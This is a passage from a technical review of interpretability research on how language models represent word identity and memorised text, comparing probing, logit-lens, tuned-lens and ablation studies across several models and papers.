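A *probe* is a small classifier trained on one layer's hidden states while the model is left unchanged. If a linear probe can predict the current word, some set of directions at that layer identifies it. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. The probes predicted a word's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), from the hidden state at the word's last token. Li and Subramani conclude that lexical identity is prominent in early layers and weakens with depth.

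The table gives the accuracy of their linear probes on English text for three of the models. The figures in brackets are for a control task in which the probe had to predict a random label assigned to each word form.

| Model | First layer | 25% depth | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.84 (0.74) | 0.74 (0.57) | 0.67 (0.52) | 0.62 (0.48) | 0.53 (0.41) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.94 (0.91) | 0.82 (0.69) | 0.69 (0.56) | 0.79 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.60) |
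| Llama-3-8B | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.79 (0.66) | 0.80 (0.65) | 0.82 (0.68) | 0.75 (0.63) |

GPT-2 small fits the conclusion well, and so does Pythia-6.9B, where accuracy falls steadily from 0.98 to 0.77. In Gemma and the Qwen and OLMo models, accuracy dips in the middle layers, partly recovers, then falls again near the output. In Llama, it hardly changes after the first quarter of the layers. Even at the last layer, the probe identifies the correct lexeme about three times in four in Gemma and Llama.

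Li and Subramani take the small gap between the real and control tasks as a sign that the probes rely on surface correlations rather than lexical structure. That matters for whether the model groups "walk" with "walked". But the control result is evidence for the narrower claim that the hidden state identifies the word, because a probe can't reliably predict an arbitrary label for "walked" unless it can distinguish "walked" from other words.

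Probe accuracy can understate or overstate how much of a word's identity a layer keeps. Rare words account for most of the errors, so part of the decline may come from the difficulty of choosing among thousands of possible answers. In late layers, a probe might also identify "Barack" from a strong prediction of "Obama", even if no separate trace of "Barack" remains. Training does seem to contribute to the decline, since probes on OLMo 2 7B and Pythia-6.9B identified lexemes more accurately at early checkpoints than at later ones.

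### Shared words and sentence similarity

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) concludes that lexical influence persists at every depth, which seems to contradict the previous conclusion. Its main test uses three sentences. The first describes people standing near a table with open pizza boxes, the second paraphrases it, and the third repeats the first but with closed boxes. At each layer, each sentence is turned into a single vector, either the average of its hidden states or the last one. The layer passes if the vectors for the first sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the vector for the third.

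Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models made errors on this test at all depths, though their later layers separated paraphrases from lookalikes more reliably. Models trained specifically to compare meanings still struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed.

Part of this result follows from the design. Llama and Gemma process text from left to right, so the hidden states for "People standing near a table with" are identical in the first and third sentences at every layer. Averaging therefore makes the two sentences' vectors more similar, whatever those hidden states represent. The failures matter to anyone who uses such vectors to search text, but they don't show that a layer stores the identity of its tokens in a readable form.

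Rizwan and colleagues trained a second set of probes to identify the exact input token. Each probe applies a learned linear map to the hidden state and compares the result with the model's own input embeddings. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest across roughly the middle half, then partly recovered before dropping again near the output. Gemma's row in the table shows much the same pattern. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on what a probe can read, and most of the apparent conflict comes from their headline claims. "Weakens with depth" describes GPT-2 better than newer models, and "persists at every depth" mainly concerns similarity between sentences.

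The similarity errors were most common around the middle layers, where token identity was hardest to read. Shared wording seems able to affect a model's vectors even where the words are hard to identify with a linear probe. It also affects the output. When Rizwan and colleagues edited facts in a model's weights, the top prediction changed on 56.6 per cent of unrelated prompts worded like the edited one, compared with 49.3 per cent of those worded differently.

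### Token erasure in multi-token words and names

Many words and most names take up several tokens. Llama-2-7b's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which conveys the word's meaning. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) expected the hidden state of a word's last token to record the tokens before it. They trained a separate linear probe for each of the model's 32 layers and each of five targets: the current token, the three before it and the one after it. They trained the probes on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

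On ordinary text, probe accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth, while accuracy for the next token rose. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy for the current and previous tokens instead collapsed in the early layers. The same happened with multi-token words, and in Llama-3-8b. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names, so the probes were probably not just bad at the kinds of token found in names.

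Feucht and colleagues read this *token erasure* as a by-product of the model replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name. They suggest that models have an *implicit vocabulary* of such units, and they built a score to find its entries. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the correct token at position t + i. The sum covers every position t in the sequence, with i equal to −1 and −2. A term is added if the token at t + i is in the sequence and subtracted if that token comes before the sequence, so the score should peak when the sequence covers exactly one unit.

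The resulting lists are suggestive but incomplete. From 500 Wikipedia articles, the method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9 per cent were multi-token words or names, but it found under 2 per cent of the multi-token words in those articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5 per cent of the recovered sequences were words or names, although some others were plausible phrases such as "gold medalists".

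Erasure alone can't raise a two-token word's score above 0.4, because only two of the five terms in the score are positive. But "storm" scored 0.72, so the rest must come from probes that got better at identifying the tokens before the word.

Busigin and Pinter (2026) later intervened on the model directly in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They artificially split words that have their own token and checked whether the hidden state near the output matched the one for the intact word. In Llama-2-7b, the split "po" + "or" works well and "err" + "or" works badly. Using *activation patching*, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another, they moved the attention output of layer 1 (counting from 0) from the "po" + "or" run to the "err" + "or" run. This closed 53 per cent of the gap between the second run's result and the hidden state for "poor". For pairs with the same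 first piece, such as "folder" and "food", the attention output carried almost nothing useful, and the layer's MLP output closed 53 per cent of the gap. So attention brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one. Across twelve models, this assembly took place in the first 6 to 30 per cent of layers.

*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) adds that models tend to assemble the beginnings of a word step by step before they assemble the whole word, so the implicit vocabulary may also contain word fragments.

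It is less clear whether the MLP looks up a stored entry for each word. Busigin and Pinter argue that it doesn't, because when they scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal size, the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, with no threshold. But a lookup would give the same curve, since adding half of a retrieved vector to the hidden state would move it part of the way towards the intact word. To test for a lookup, they would need to vary the MLP's input.

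Either way, the results place the assembly of words in early layers. The model must have learned something about "northeastern" as a unit, since its meaning doesn't follow from the four pieces. These experiments don't indicate that a model compresses something much longer, such as a memorised passage of 50 tokens, into a single hidden state. Late layers may do the reverse and spell out a unit. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier research on neurons of this kind, which might fire on "st" and promote "rag" so that the model can write "straggler".

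### Token and concept subspaces

Models also copy words from earlier in the prompt, using attention heads called *induction heads*. If the prompt contains "waxwing", split as "w", "ax" and "wing", and "w" appears again later, an induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and raises its logit. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of head, which copies whole words or names.

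To find the first type, which they call *token heads*, they built prompts in which a random sequence appeared twice. They recorded a head's output just before a repeated token was due, then inserted it into a run where the first copy had different tokens. The head's score was the resulting rise in the probability of the correct next token. To find *concept heads*, they put a name after the random sequence and measured the rise in the probability of the name's second token at the point where its first was due. A head that makes the second token more likely this early is probably carrying the whole name.

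In the four models tested, concept heads were concentrated in early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. A head can copy only what the hidden state at the earlier position still contains at that layer, so the late token heads are good evidence that hidden states in late layers still contain, in a usable form, the identity of the token just read.

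Switching off the token heads in Llama-2-7b stopped it from copying nonsense, while switching off the concept heads made it worse at translating and producing synonyms. Either set alone was enough for copying English words. With 32 token heads off, the model paraphrased a sentence it had been copying exactly, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines".

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* uses these heads to pick out directions in Llama-2-7b's hidden states. Each head passes what it reads through a value matrix V and an output matrix O, so the product OV determines what it can copy. The sum of these products over the 80 strongest token heads gives a matrix called the *token lens*, and the 80 strongest concept heads give the *concept lens*:

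L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

Multiplying a hidden state by L should keep what those heads copy and suppress the rest. An old test for word vectors is to take the vector for Athens, subtract Greece, add China and see whether the nearest vector is Beijing. This worked 80 per cent of the time with the concept lens and 47 per cent with raw hidden states. For spelling changes such as code and coding, the *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* project page reports accuracy of around 80 per cent with the token lens and around 30 per cent with raw hidden states.

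"Subspace" is an approximate term here. A single head's OV matrix can write in at most 128 of Llama-2-7b's 4,096 dimensions, but the sum over 80 heads has full rank, so neither lens is a projector and neither strictly discards anything. Keeping only the 256 strongest singular directions largely preserved accuracy, so it is reasonable to speak of a 256-dimensional subspace for these tasks, one sixteenth of the hidden state's dimensions.

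The scores also have limits. The test looked for the nearest vector only among the words in the same task, not the whole vocabulary. On three of the fourteen original tasks, including comparatives and superlatives, the targeted lenses did no better than the sum of all the model's heads. The opposites task failed, as it had to, because the same step would have to lead from "possible" to "impossible" and back again.

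Token heads read the identity of an input token at an earlier position and write it at the current position as a prediction. So when a late direction raises the logit of "wine", the word may have been copied from the prompt.

### Copying from the prompt and recalling training text

All the tests that identify these heads put the words to be copied in the prompt. Many use random sequences, which the model can't have memorised. When a model recalls memorised text, there may be no earlier copy of the next word for a head to attend to. The output alone may not show whether the model copied the text or recalled it, as in Cooper and colleagues' repetition test.

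*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) shows that a dedicated component can take over much of the copying. Its models have a built-in copying head and learned only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, by the paper's measure on random sequences of length 128. The models with the copying head were also better at copying. These results are about copying from a prompt and don't show how models recall training text.

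The paraphrasing result doesn't settle that either, because Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b the sentence about "my comments to his lines" to copy and didn't test whether the model could produce it from memory. The sentence comes from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*, so it may well have been in the model's training data.

Copying heads could still help with recall. A passage from a novel repeats its characters' names, and once a name has appeared in the prompt, a token head can copy it. An exact-match score would count these copied names as recalled from memory. An experiment that switches off the heads on memorised text would be more informative if it scored words that had already appeared separately from those that had not.

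## Reading predictions layer by layer on memorised text

A trained probe may learn to extract information that the model never uses. The logit lens avoids this by using the model's own output step. On a memorised passage, it shows the depth at which the next word becomes the leading candidate and the depth at which its probability becomes high. These readings alone are weak evidence that early layers recall the passage and late layers turn it into output, though researchers have used them to argue this and may be right.

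### The logit lens

For a hidden state h at any layer, the lens computes

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. At the last layer, p is the model's actual prediction. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The early guesses were often wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess at one point would have made the word "autoreceptor", and later layers settled on "autoregressive". By the middle layers, the model's final choice was usually among the leading candidates, even where it didn't yet rank first.

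The lens is not guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still compute the same predictions, but the lens would then produce nonsense at every layer except the last. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

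The post also gives an example of information the lens can miss. The first sentence of the prompt was about people using "plasma" to mean a state of matter. The second began similarly and stopped just before "plasma" was due again. The model correctly predicted the word, but it came near the top of the lens's predictions only in the very last layers. The model must still have kept some record of the word throughout, since it had to copy it from earlier in the prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to such tools for non-experts, cautions that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

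### Memorised idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, were among the first to use such readings to study memorisation. They wanted text that a model could complete only from memory, and idioms suit this because their last word is fixed but hard to infer from the words before it. For example, "wine" or "water" could follow "crying over spilt" as sensibly as "milk".

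The idioms came from four sources. Filters removed those shorter than four words, those whose last word was close in meaning to an earlier word, and those that at least three of four test models could predict from a fragment of the phrase. The filters removed more than half of the idioms and left 814.

They gave each model an idiom without its last word and counted the idiom as memorised if the model supplied that word. GPT-2 medium completed 364 idioms and GPT-2 large 392. The two sizes of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in masked words, completed 230 and 305. For comparison, the researchers used snippets of Wikipedia and the idioms that each model failed to complete. At every layer they recorded the rank and probability of the token that the model finally predicted, whether or not it was right.

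For memorised idioms, the token's rank improved first and its probability rose later. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the rank improved until layer 20 while the probability stayed below 0.1, and then the probability climbed steeply. The final probability averaged above 0.6 in all four models, compared with about 0.2 for the other idioms and for Wikipedia, where the two phases were much less clear. Haviv and colleagues call the phases *candidate promotion* and *confidence boosting*, and they conclude that the early layers store and retrieve memorised text.

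Softmax could produce much of this pattern without any division of labour between layers. Suppose that all tokens start level in a 24-layer model with GPT-2's vocabulary, and that every layer raises one token's logit by the same amount. That token ranks first from layer 1 onwards, but its probability stays low for a long time because it has 50,256 competitors:

| Gain in logit per layer | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 21 | Layer 24 |
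|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.47 | 0.006 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

With the larger gain, the probability climbs from 0.09 to 0.61 in the last quarter of the network, although those layers contribute no more than the others. The final values are close to those that Haviv and colleagues measured for ordinary text and for memorised idioms. Real logits don't rise this evenly, but the example shows that probability can surge late without a special late process, and that a steeper surge for memorised idioms may only reflect their higher final probability.

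Averaging also exaggerates the first phase. In GPT-2 medium, the final token's average rank at the start was about 6,000 for memorised idioms and 3,000 for the comparison text. But when the researchers grouped the memorised idioms by how their readings developed, 55 per cent fell into a group whose final token already ranked high at the start, so the other 45 per cent account for most of the average.

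To test whether earlier layers add information to the final output, Haviv and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell memorised idioms from others. Using only the final probability, it was right for 74 to 83 per cent of idioms, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50. Using the probabilities from every layer raised accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points. The earlier layers therefore help to identify memorised idioms, but most of the difference is already visible in the final probability.

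Intervening on the model gives better evidence. The researchers tested GPT-2 medium on 100 idioms it had memorised while switching off MLP neurons in up to three consecutive layers at a time. In each of these layers, they switched off either the ten neurons that contributed most to the layer's output or all the neurons except those ten.

Switching off all but ten neurons in the first layer changed the predicted word for every idiom. Switching off just the top ten in that layer also badly disrupted the predictions. The effect of switching off all but ten fell sharply over the first ten layers and more slowly after that. From layer 11 on, the right word generally remained the top prediction, although its probability fell by up to 33 per cent.

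This suggests that no short run of late MLPs is essential for choosing the last word of an idiom in GPT-2 medium. It's weaker evidence that the early layers store the idiom, because switching off thousands of neurons in an early layer also corrupts the input to every later layer. That damage might have changed the prediction for any sentence, and the researchers tested only memorised idioms.

They also applied the lens to 17,855 factual statements, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French", of which GPT-2 medium completed 786 correctly. The two phases appeared again, but this time the average probability fell from 0.62 to 0.21 over the last two layers. In 82 of 100 cases they checked by hand, the model's top five candidates included more than one correct continuation. Late layers can evidently lower confidence as well as raise it, as the confidence-regulating neurons in GPT-2's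 last layer do.

### The same late jump in memorised and other text

The idiom study covered older models and single words. Chen and colleagues applied the lens to 32-token continuations in six families of models: Pythia, StarCoder, OpenLLaMA and three generations of OLMo, with up to 32 billion parameters. Probabilities rose gradually in the early layers and then jumped in the later ones, whether or not the model had memorised the text. Memorised tokens reached much higher probabilities in the later layers than non-memorised ones, often by more than 0.5, and became highly predictable well before the final layer.

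The jump occurs on both memorised and non-memorised text, which is evidence against a late mechanism specific to memorisation. If such a mechanism caused the jump, the jump should be missing or appear at a different depth when the model processes text it hasn't memorised. The late layers are probably doing something needed for every prediction. Chen and colleagues also describe the jump as primarily a general mechanism for producing output.

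Late layers may still hold information specific to a passage. One late neuron might fire only in a memorised speech and promote the speech's next word, while another promotes "of" after "because" in any text. Both would produce a jump at the same depth, so curves averaged over many tokens can't distinguish them. The higher curve for memorised text is consistent with some neurons being of the first kind.

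The choice of comparison text may also widen the gap between the curves. Chen and colleagues count a sequence as unmemorised if the model gets none of its 32 tokens right. This excludes nearly all predictable text, because a competent model would get at least part of it right. The memorised group contains a lot of code and other structured text.

Chen and colleagues looked for parts of the network that memorised text depends on by adding random noise to the hidden states at the first layer. The noise was up to half the typical size of the hidden states' values. They compared the outputs of attention heads and MLPs with those from a clean run. The two runs differed most in the early layers and became more alike later, so the models removed part of the disturbance. The models recovered less fully on memorised sequences. MLP outputs for memorised sequences were closer to the clean run than those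 for other text in the early layers, but further from it in the later layers.

Chen and colleagues propose that early layers set up the features and routing for exact recall and that late layers turn this information into output probabilities. Their noise test is consistent with this proposal but can't establish it, because they added noise only at the first layer. Noise there blurs the identity of the words in the prompt before later layers process them. Recalling a passage depends on exact wording, so this should hurt recall wherever the passage is stored. Adding the same amount of noise at a middle or late layer would be a useful comparison.

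The noise did affect some memorised sequences more than others. At the highest noise level, code and other structured text made up 91 per cent of the sequences that Pythia 12B still reproduced in full, up from 74 per cent without noise. In the original OLMo 7B, the share rose from 50 to 91 per cent. Structured text may have survived because a model can often rebuild it from its pattern. The share barely changed in OLMo 2 13B or OLMo 3 32B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to more capable models using meaning to memorise ordinary prose.

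They also disabled attention heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. They measured a head's importance as the share of tokens that changed when the model regenerated the memorised sequence. In the smallest first-generation OLMo model, disabling one head in the first layer changed about 15 per cent of the output tokens on average, compared with about 5 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter version.

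The most important fifth of heads was much the same for different passages of one type, such as two pieces of mathematical text. The overlap was 58 to 97 per cent, depending on the model, as measured by the Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either). Between types of text it averaged 14 to 52 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for randomly chosen heads. In OLMo 3 32B, 1.4 per cent of all heads were important for every type of text, while Pythia 12B had no such heads.

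In Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B, the two models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, these widely shared heads were most common in the early-to-middle layers, though OLMo 2 also had a fair number in later layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that such heads may serve memorisation itself. But they scored heads only on memorised sequences, so a head that matters for every type of memorised text may be one that the model needs for any text.

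### Leaked answers in Qwen2.5-Math

Another set of readings comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model answers questions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, improved on standard benchmarks even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Earlier researchers had argued that the benchmark questions were in the model's original training data, and that the extra training helped the model retrieve their answers. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside the model. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this extra training and right afterwards.

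Yan and colleagues' clearest lens example comes from a question whose answer is 4. They sampled two solutions from the model, one ending in 4 and one ending in 3. In the successful run, the MLP at layer 19 of 28, counting from 0, produced an early signal. It faded at layers 21 and 22, and the MLP at layer 23 then strongly promoted "4". In the failed run, the signal at layer 19 was weaker. The MLPs at layers 23 to 25 still promoted "4", but not enough to change the outcome. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt the hidden state to it. Two more leaked questions showed a similar pattern.

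Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which could not complete the benchmark questions from memory, served as controls. After the same kind of training, the answer's probability stayed close to zero through most of the network and rose only in the last few layers, whether the final answer was right or wrong. This training therefore does not produce the earlier signal seen in Qwen in every model. But Llama and OLMo also differ from Qwen in architecture, training and mathematical ability, so leaked answers aren't the only possible cause.

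Qwen3-8B also seems to have had the benchmarks in its training data. Its lens readings resembled those of Qwen2.5-Math, but copying internal vectors from the trained version into the original one produced results like those of the control models.

Which of these layers count as late depends on the definition. Layers 18 to 20 come just before the last quarter of the network, while layer 23, where an MLP strongly promotes the answer, is within it. By Yan and colleagues' account, therefore, a late MLP still writes the stored answer even in a run where the model gets the question wrong.

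They also replaced the MLP weights in selected layers with those from before the extra training. The figures are accuracies on leaked questions, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Original model | After training | Layers 18–20 reset | Layers 21–22 reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78 | 98 | 86 | 92 |
| MinervaMath | 50 | 88 | 72 | 78 |

Yan and colleagues infer that layers 18 to 20 matter more, but the first reset covers three layers and the second only two. Per layer, accuracy on MATH-500 falls by 4 percentage points in the first reset and 3 in the second, and accuracy on MinervaMath falls by about 5 in both, so there is little evidence that the earlier group has a special role. The original model's scores are also odd, given that the researchers had selected questions it got wrong, but its answers presumably vary between runs.

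A better control used the same model on LiveMathBench, a benchmark that Yan and colleagues consider free of leaks. Accuracy on the equivalent questions stayed at 70 per cent under all the resets, so the reset layers seem to matter more for leaked questions than for mathematics in general. But the resets undo only the changes from the extra training. The original model already answered many of the leaked questions correctly, so much of what it had memorised may be in weights that this experiment didn't alter.

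### Predictions that the logit lens misses

All these readings depend on hidden states representing a prediction in the form that the unembedding matrix reads. The example with milk, wine and water shows how that can fail, again ignoring normalisation. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0, 2), and no token's output vector uses the third coordinate. The logits are 2, 1 and 1, so the lens gives "milk". If a later layer adds the third coordinate to the second, the hidden state becomes (1, 2, 2), the logits become 2, 3 and −1, and the model outputs "wine". The earlier hidden state already contained the information that led to "wine", but in the third coordinate, which the lens ignores.

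A *learned lens*, often called a tuned lens, tries to correct for this. It replaces h with

(I + A)h + b

before applying the normalisation and the unembedding matrix. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. Researchers train the matrix A and the vector b separately for each layer, so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. In the example, a matrix that copied the third coordinate into the second would let the lens read "wine" straight away.

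Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained such lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After the first layer, the learned lens ranked the model's final prediction first at 28 to 33 per cent of positions. The ordinary logit lens did so at about 1 per cent in the early layers. Through the middle of the network, the learned lens rose to about 56 per cent, while the logit lens stayed between 3 and 10 per cent. The logit lens began to catch up only in roughly the last fifth of the layers, where it reached 30 to 50 per cent.

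In those last layers, updates to the residual stream grew up to tenfold and concentrated on fewer directions, and the MLPs contributed more than attention. Lombardo and colleagues interpret this as the model converting its chosen token into a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. If so, the late jump in logit-lens probability partly reflects a change of format, and the model may have selected the memorised word much earlier. They used ordinary text, so their result fits well with the jump that Chen and colleagues found for both kinds of text.

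But a learned lens can make predictions of its own. After one layer, the hidden state still identifies the word just read, and a trained matrix can learn that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" even if the model has not yet computed this. The ordinary lens has no trained parts, so it detects only information that is already there, as *Reason to Rote* (2025) points out in a study of models that memorised wrong labels. Training the same kind of learned lens on the token embeddings, before any layer has run, would show how much of the 28 to 33 per cent comes from common word pairs. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

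Researchers at Anthropic designed another correction, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, which they present in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Instead of training a matrix to match the output, they measure how a small change to a hidden state affects the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones. The average of these effects over a thousand prompts gives a matrix J for each layer, and the lens computes

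p = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Setting J to the identity matrix gives the ordinary logit lens. In Anthropic's models, the two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers and diverged in earlier ones. Lenses trained on the output tended to show the final answer while the model was still computing intermediate steps.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the middle layers gave readings such as "orange" and "fruit", while the final layers gave "edly", the rest of the word. So the top readings in a model's middle layers may be unrelated to the next token even when the model is reproducing text exactly. However, the model was copying this sentence from its prompt, and recall from training may work differently.

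In an independent test on GPT-2 small and medium, the J-lens was worse than the plain logit lens at recovering the model's own next-token prediction at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. These results don't completely refute the J-lens, since Anthropic used about a thousand prompts and much larger models, and the J-lens isn't mainly a tool for predicting the next token. But they show that a correction fitted to a model can give worse readings than no correction.

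The test also showed that a lens can score well by rank just by favouring common tokens. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in J, the lens scored best at seven of the 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all of them generic filler such as commas. Rare words such as names and numbers would be a better test for studies of memorised text, because general frequency does little to predict them.

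The logit lens also seems to work unusually well on GPT-2. In the small model, the median rank of the final prediction was between 1 and 43 at every layer tested. Misalignment is therefore less of a concern for the GPT-2 results on idioms than for readings from Qwen or OLMo. Experiments that change the model, such as switching off neurons or resetting weights, avoid the problem because they measure the final output and don't depend on interpreting hidden states.

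### Memorised or merely predictable

The other main problem, which better lenses can't solve, is that memorised text usually has one likely continuation, so high confidence in late layers may reflect this rather than memory. Haviv and colleagues point out that an idiom has a single correct ending, whereas a Wikipedia sentence can usually continue in many ways, so a model should be more confident about the idiom in any case. Their results on facts fit this explanation, since confidence fell sharply in the last two layers on statements that mostly had several acceptable endings.

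The filters in the idiom study deal with part of the problem by making it unlikely that a model could work out the last word without having seen the idiom, but they don't equalise the model's confidence across the two groups. The comparison idioms are the ones the model failed to complete, so we would expect it to give their last words a lower final probability. A fairer comparison would pair each memorised idiom with an unmemorised sentence whose last word gets the same final probability, for example because the word follows from grammar or arithmetic. If the curves still differed in earlier layers, predictability at the output couldn't explain the difference.

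*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) scores text by dividing the probability of a continuation given its prompt by its probability without the prompt. In the OPT and Llama models, natural-looking English tended to score low, including a passage of ordinary dialogue from a novel. Web addresses, heavily formatted text, niche subjects and boilerplate such as companies' terms and conditions scored high.

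This removes continuations that are likely anywhere, but not those that the prompt makes predictable. If a prompt lists the first twenty lines of a regular table, the next line will score high even if the model has never seen the table. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with a less exposed reference model handles this case better, because both models can follow the pattern. None of the layer-by-layer studies of idioms, 32-token continuations or leaked answers applied either method to its readings.

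The most direct control keeps the text the same and changes whether the model has trained on it. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LogitTrace* with questions from mathematics benchmarks. They first used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 at the start of the model's answer. The model's preference for particular digits tended to form in earlier layers on questions it could complete word for word than on newer questions, where it built up more gradually. A small classifier trained on these readings in Qwen2.5-7B flagged 95.6 per cent of the questions the model could complete and 5.6 per cent of the newer ones.

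The two groups in that comparison come from different benchmarks, so they may differ in difficulty or in the form of their answers. The contamination labels are also uncertain. Yan and colleagues treat Minerva Math as contaminated for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model both papers study, while He and colleagues treat it as clean.

He and colleagues then took a set of questions that the classifier had mostly judged clean and trained a model on them for 32 passes, without changing the classifier. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices in place of the full weights. In the largest version, the share of questions the model could complete exactly rose from 17.8 to 78.5 per cent, and the share the classifier flagged rose from 2.2 to 45.1 per cent. Since the questions were the same before and after, their wording and difficulty can't explain the change.

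The result supports a link between memorisation and settling on an answer in earlier layers, although most pretraining doesn't repeat text so heavily. The classifier still missed more than half of the questions, even though the model could by then reproduce most of them exactly. A model can therefore memorise a question without showing this early signal, so an answer that appears only in late layers isn't evidence that the model worked it out rather than recalled it.

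## Switching off late layers, attention heads and neurons

Several models stop reciting memorised text when researchers switch off attention in their late layers, and lose little on standard benchmarks. This doesn't show that the late layers hold the text, because switching off a single head in the first layer of a small Pythia model has much the same effect on recitation. Earlier work also disagreed about which kind of component matters. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, note that one group traced memorised text to MLP layers and another to attention heads. Part of the disagreement comes from drawing conclusions that ablation can't support.

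### What removing a part can show

If removing part of a model stops it reproducing a passage, the model needed that part, but the part may hold no information about the passage. In the earlier three-coordinate example, a later layer changed the top word from milk to wine by adding the hidden state's third coordinate to its second. Removing that layer brings milk back, even if the layer does the same addition for every text. The information specific to this passage came from whichever earlier layer wrote the third coordinate. Removing that earlier layer would also bring milk back, so ablation alone can't tell the two layers apart. Checking other text helps, because removing a general-purpose step should damage many predictions.

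Ablation can also understate a part's importance. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer increased the effect of another, which made up for some of the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found the same kind of compensation when they removed single heads from models in several families. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Some of it came from the final normalisation, whose divisor changes when a head's output is removed.

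Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts aren't reacting to damage at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and varied the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most. A setting of λ = 1 left the signal alone, 0 removed it and −1 reversed it. The contribution of a later component to the right answer followed a straight line:

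E(λ) = a + γλ

Of 81 later components, 52 had a reliably negative slope γ and 16 a positive one. A component with a negative slope already counteracts the signal in the intact model, so removing the signal also removes this counteracting effect. Suppose a head raises a word's logit by 3, and a later neuron lowers it by a third of whatever the head adds. Removing the head then lowers the logit by only 2. Some components with negative slopes are in the last layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, so an experiment on an early or middle layer may understate that layer's role because late neurons offset part of the change.

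The same work shows why different kinds of ablation can give different results. Replacing an activation with zero, or with its average, corresponds to a different λ on every prompt, so two studies that both "remove" a head may remove different amounts of its signal.

Exact-match scoring has the opposite bias, since it magnifies slight damage. If a model still predicts each token of a passage correctly 97 per cent of the time after an ablation, and its errors are independent, it will complete 32 tokens without a mistake 38 per cent of the time, and 50 tokens 22 per cent of the time. The same damage might barely lower the model's score on a multiple-choice benchmark.

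### Bypassing attention one layer at a time

The main evidence for late layers comes from Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal's *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025). They tested six models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, two from GPT-Neo, an older open family, and four from Pythia. For each family they collected 15,000 training passages that models of every size had mostly memorised. The GPT-Neo models were given 150 tokens and had to reproduce the next 50, while the Pythia models were given 32 and had to reproduce the next 32.

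In every head of a chosen layer, Menta and colleagues replaced the table of attention weights, which mixes the value vectors V from different positions, with the identity matrix I:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V becomes I V = V

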